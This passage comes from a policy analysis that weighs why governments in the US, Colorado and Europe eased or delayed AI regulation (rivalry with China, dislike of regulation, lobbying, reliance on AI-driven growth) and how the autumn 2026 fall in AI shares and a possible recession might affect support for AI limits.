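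One way to separate the reasons is to ask whether officials would probably have made the same decisions if AI had added nothing to growth. Rivalry with China would probably have been reason enough, because a president who sees AI as a contest with one winner would want to win it in any economy. Dislike of regulation would probably have been enough too. Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI oversight when he returned to office in January 2025, before anyone was arguing that AI investment was holding up the economy, and Polis had doubts about Colorado's law when he signed it.

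The effect of lobbying is harder to separate from that of economic dependence. Sacks, Musk and Zuckerberg could reach Trump by phone partly because their industry matters so much to the economy. But they are also rich, and two of them had worked for him, so he might well have taken their calls even if AI were a small industry. In Europe, the companies that asked for a pause were mostly buyers of AI or makers of other products, and their influence came from the size of older industries rather than from an AI boom.

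Growth was probably a reason for all five decisions but not the deciding reason for any of them. This judgment relies heavily on officials' public statements, and officials have reasons to be selective. Competing with China is a more appealing reason to give the public than keeping share prices high, so a government that privately feared a market crash might give the same explanation as one that cared only about China.

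### After the fall in AI shares

The sell-off in AI shares in the autumn of 2026 gave governments a new reason to protect the industry, so it partly tests whether falling share prices quickly turn governments against limits. If they do, there should have been weaker proposals or new delays in the weeks after November 5.

Trump sent mixed signals about limiting AI. Reuters reported in early November that he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China. On November 19, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation". He had also defended data centers the day after the worst of the sell-off. It is not clear that the market changed his position, since he had opposed limits more fiercely in September, a week before AI shares helped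 take the Nasdaq to a record.

Bills in Congress became stricter. The MONITOR and SAFE AI proposals appeared about four weeks after the sell-off, and Hashim and colleagues consider them the strongest so far. The deadline for hiring outside auditors came in the same week. At the least, a sell-off of this size did not stop some legislators and officials from asking for more limits on AI.

The election weakens this evidence because the Democrats' victory encouraged them to write ambitious bills and may also have helped push share prices down. Introducing a bill also carries little political risk. A legislator can put their name on the SAFE AI Act in December, when nobody has lost a job because of it, even if they would abandon it at the first sign of layoffs.

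### Why a recession could turn out differently

AI shares fell in the autumn of 2026 while the economy was growing quickly. A recession would cause layoffs across the country and drain state budgets. Events that autumn therefore can't show whether unemployment weakens support for AI limits as it did for environmental protection.

Governments also had few costly limits to give up. Colorado's law never took effect, Europe's high-risk duties had not begun, and the American testing order was voluntary. The rules that did take effect, such as California's, mostly require documentation and reporting, which cost too little to noticeably affect national growth. No government has yet had to choose between keeping a cap on AI training and regaining a percentage point of growth.

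Governments that back away from low-cost limits in good times may also drop costly ones in bad times, but this is not certain, because low-cost limits have few committed defenders. Hardly anyone would vote on the basis of a 90-day voluntary test. Governments would probably adopt a strict cap only after something had badly frightened the public, and a frightened public might defend it through a recession.

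Events in 2028 may provide a better test of whether governments keep AI limits under economic pressure. Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall that year, when the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems will be taking effect. In the United States, most of the SAFE AI Act would apply from 18 months after it became law. If that happened in March 2027, those limits would start in September 2028, two months before a presidential election.
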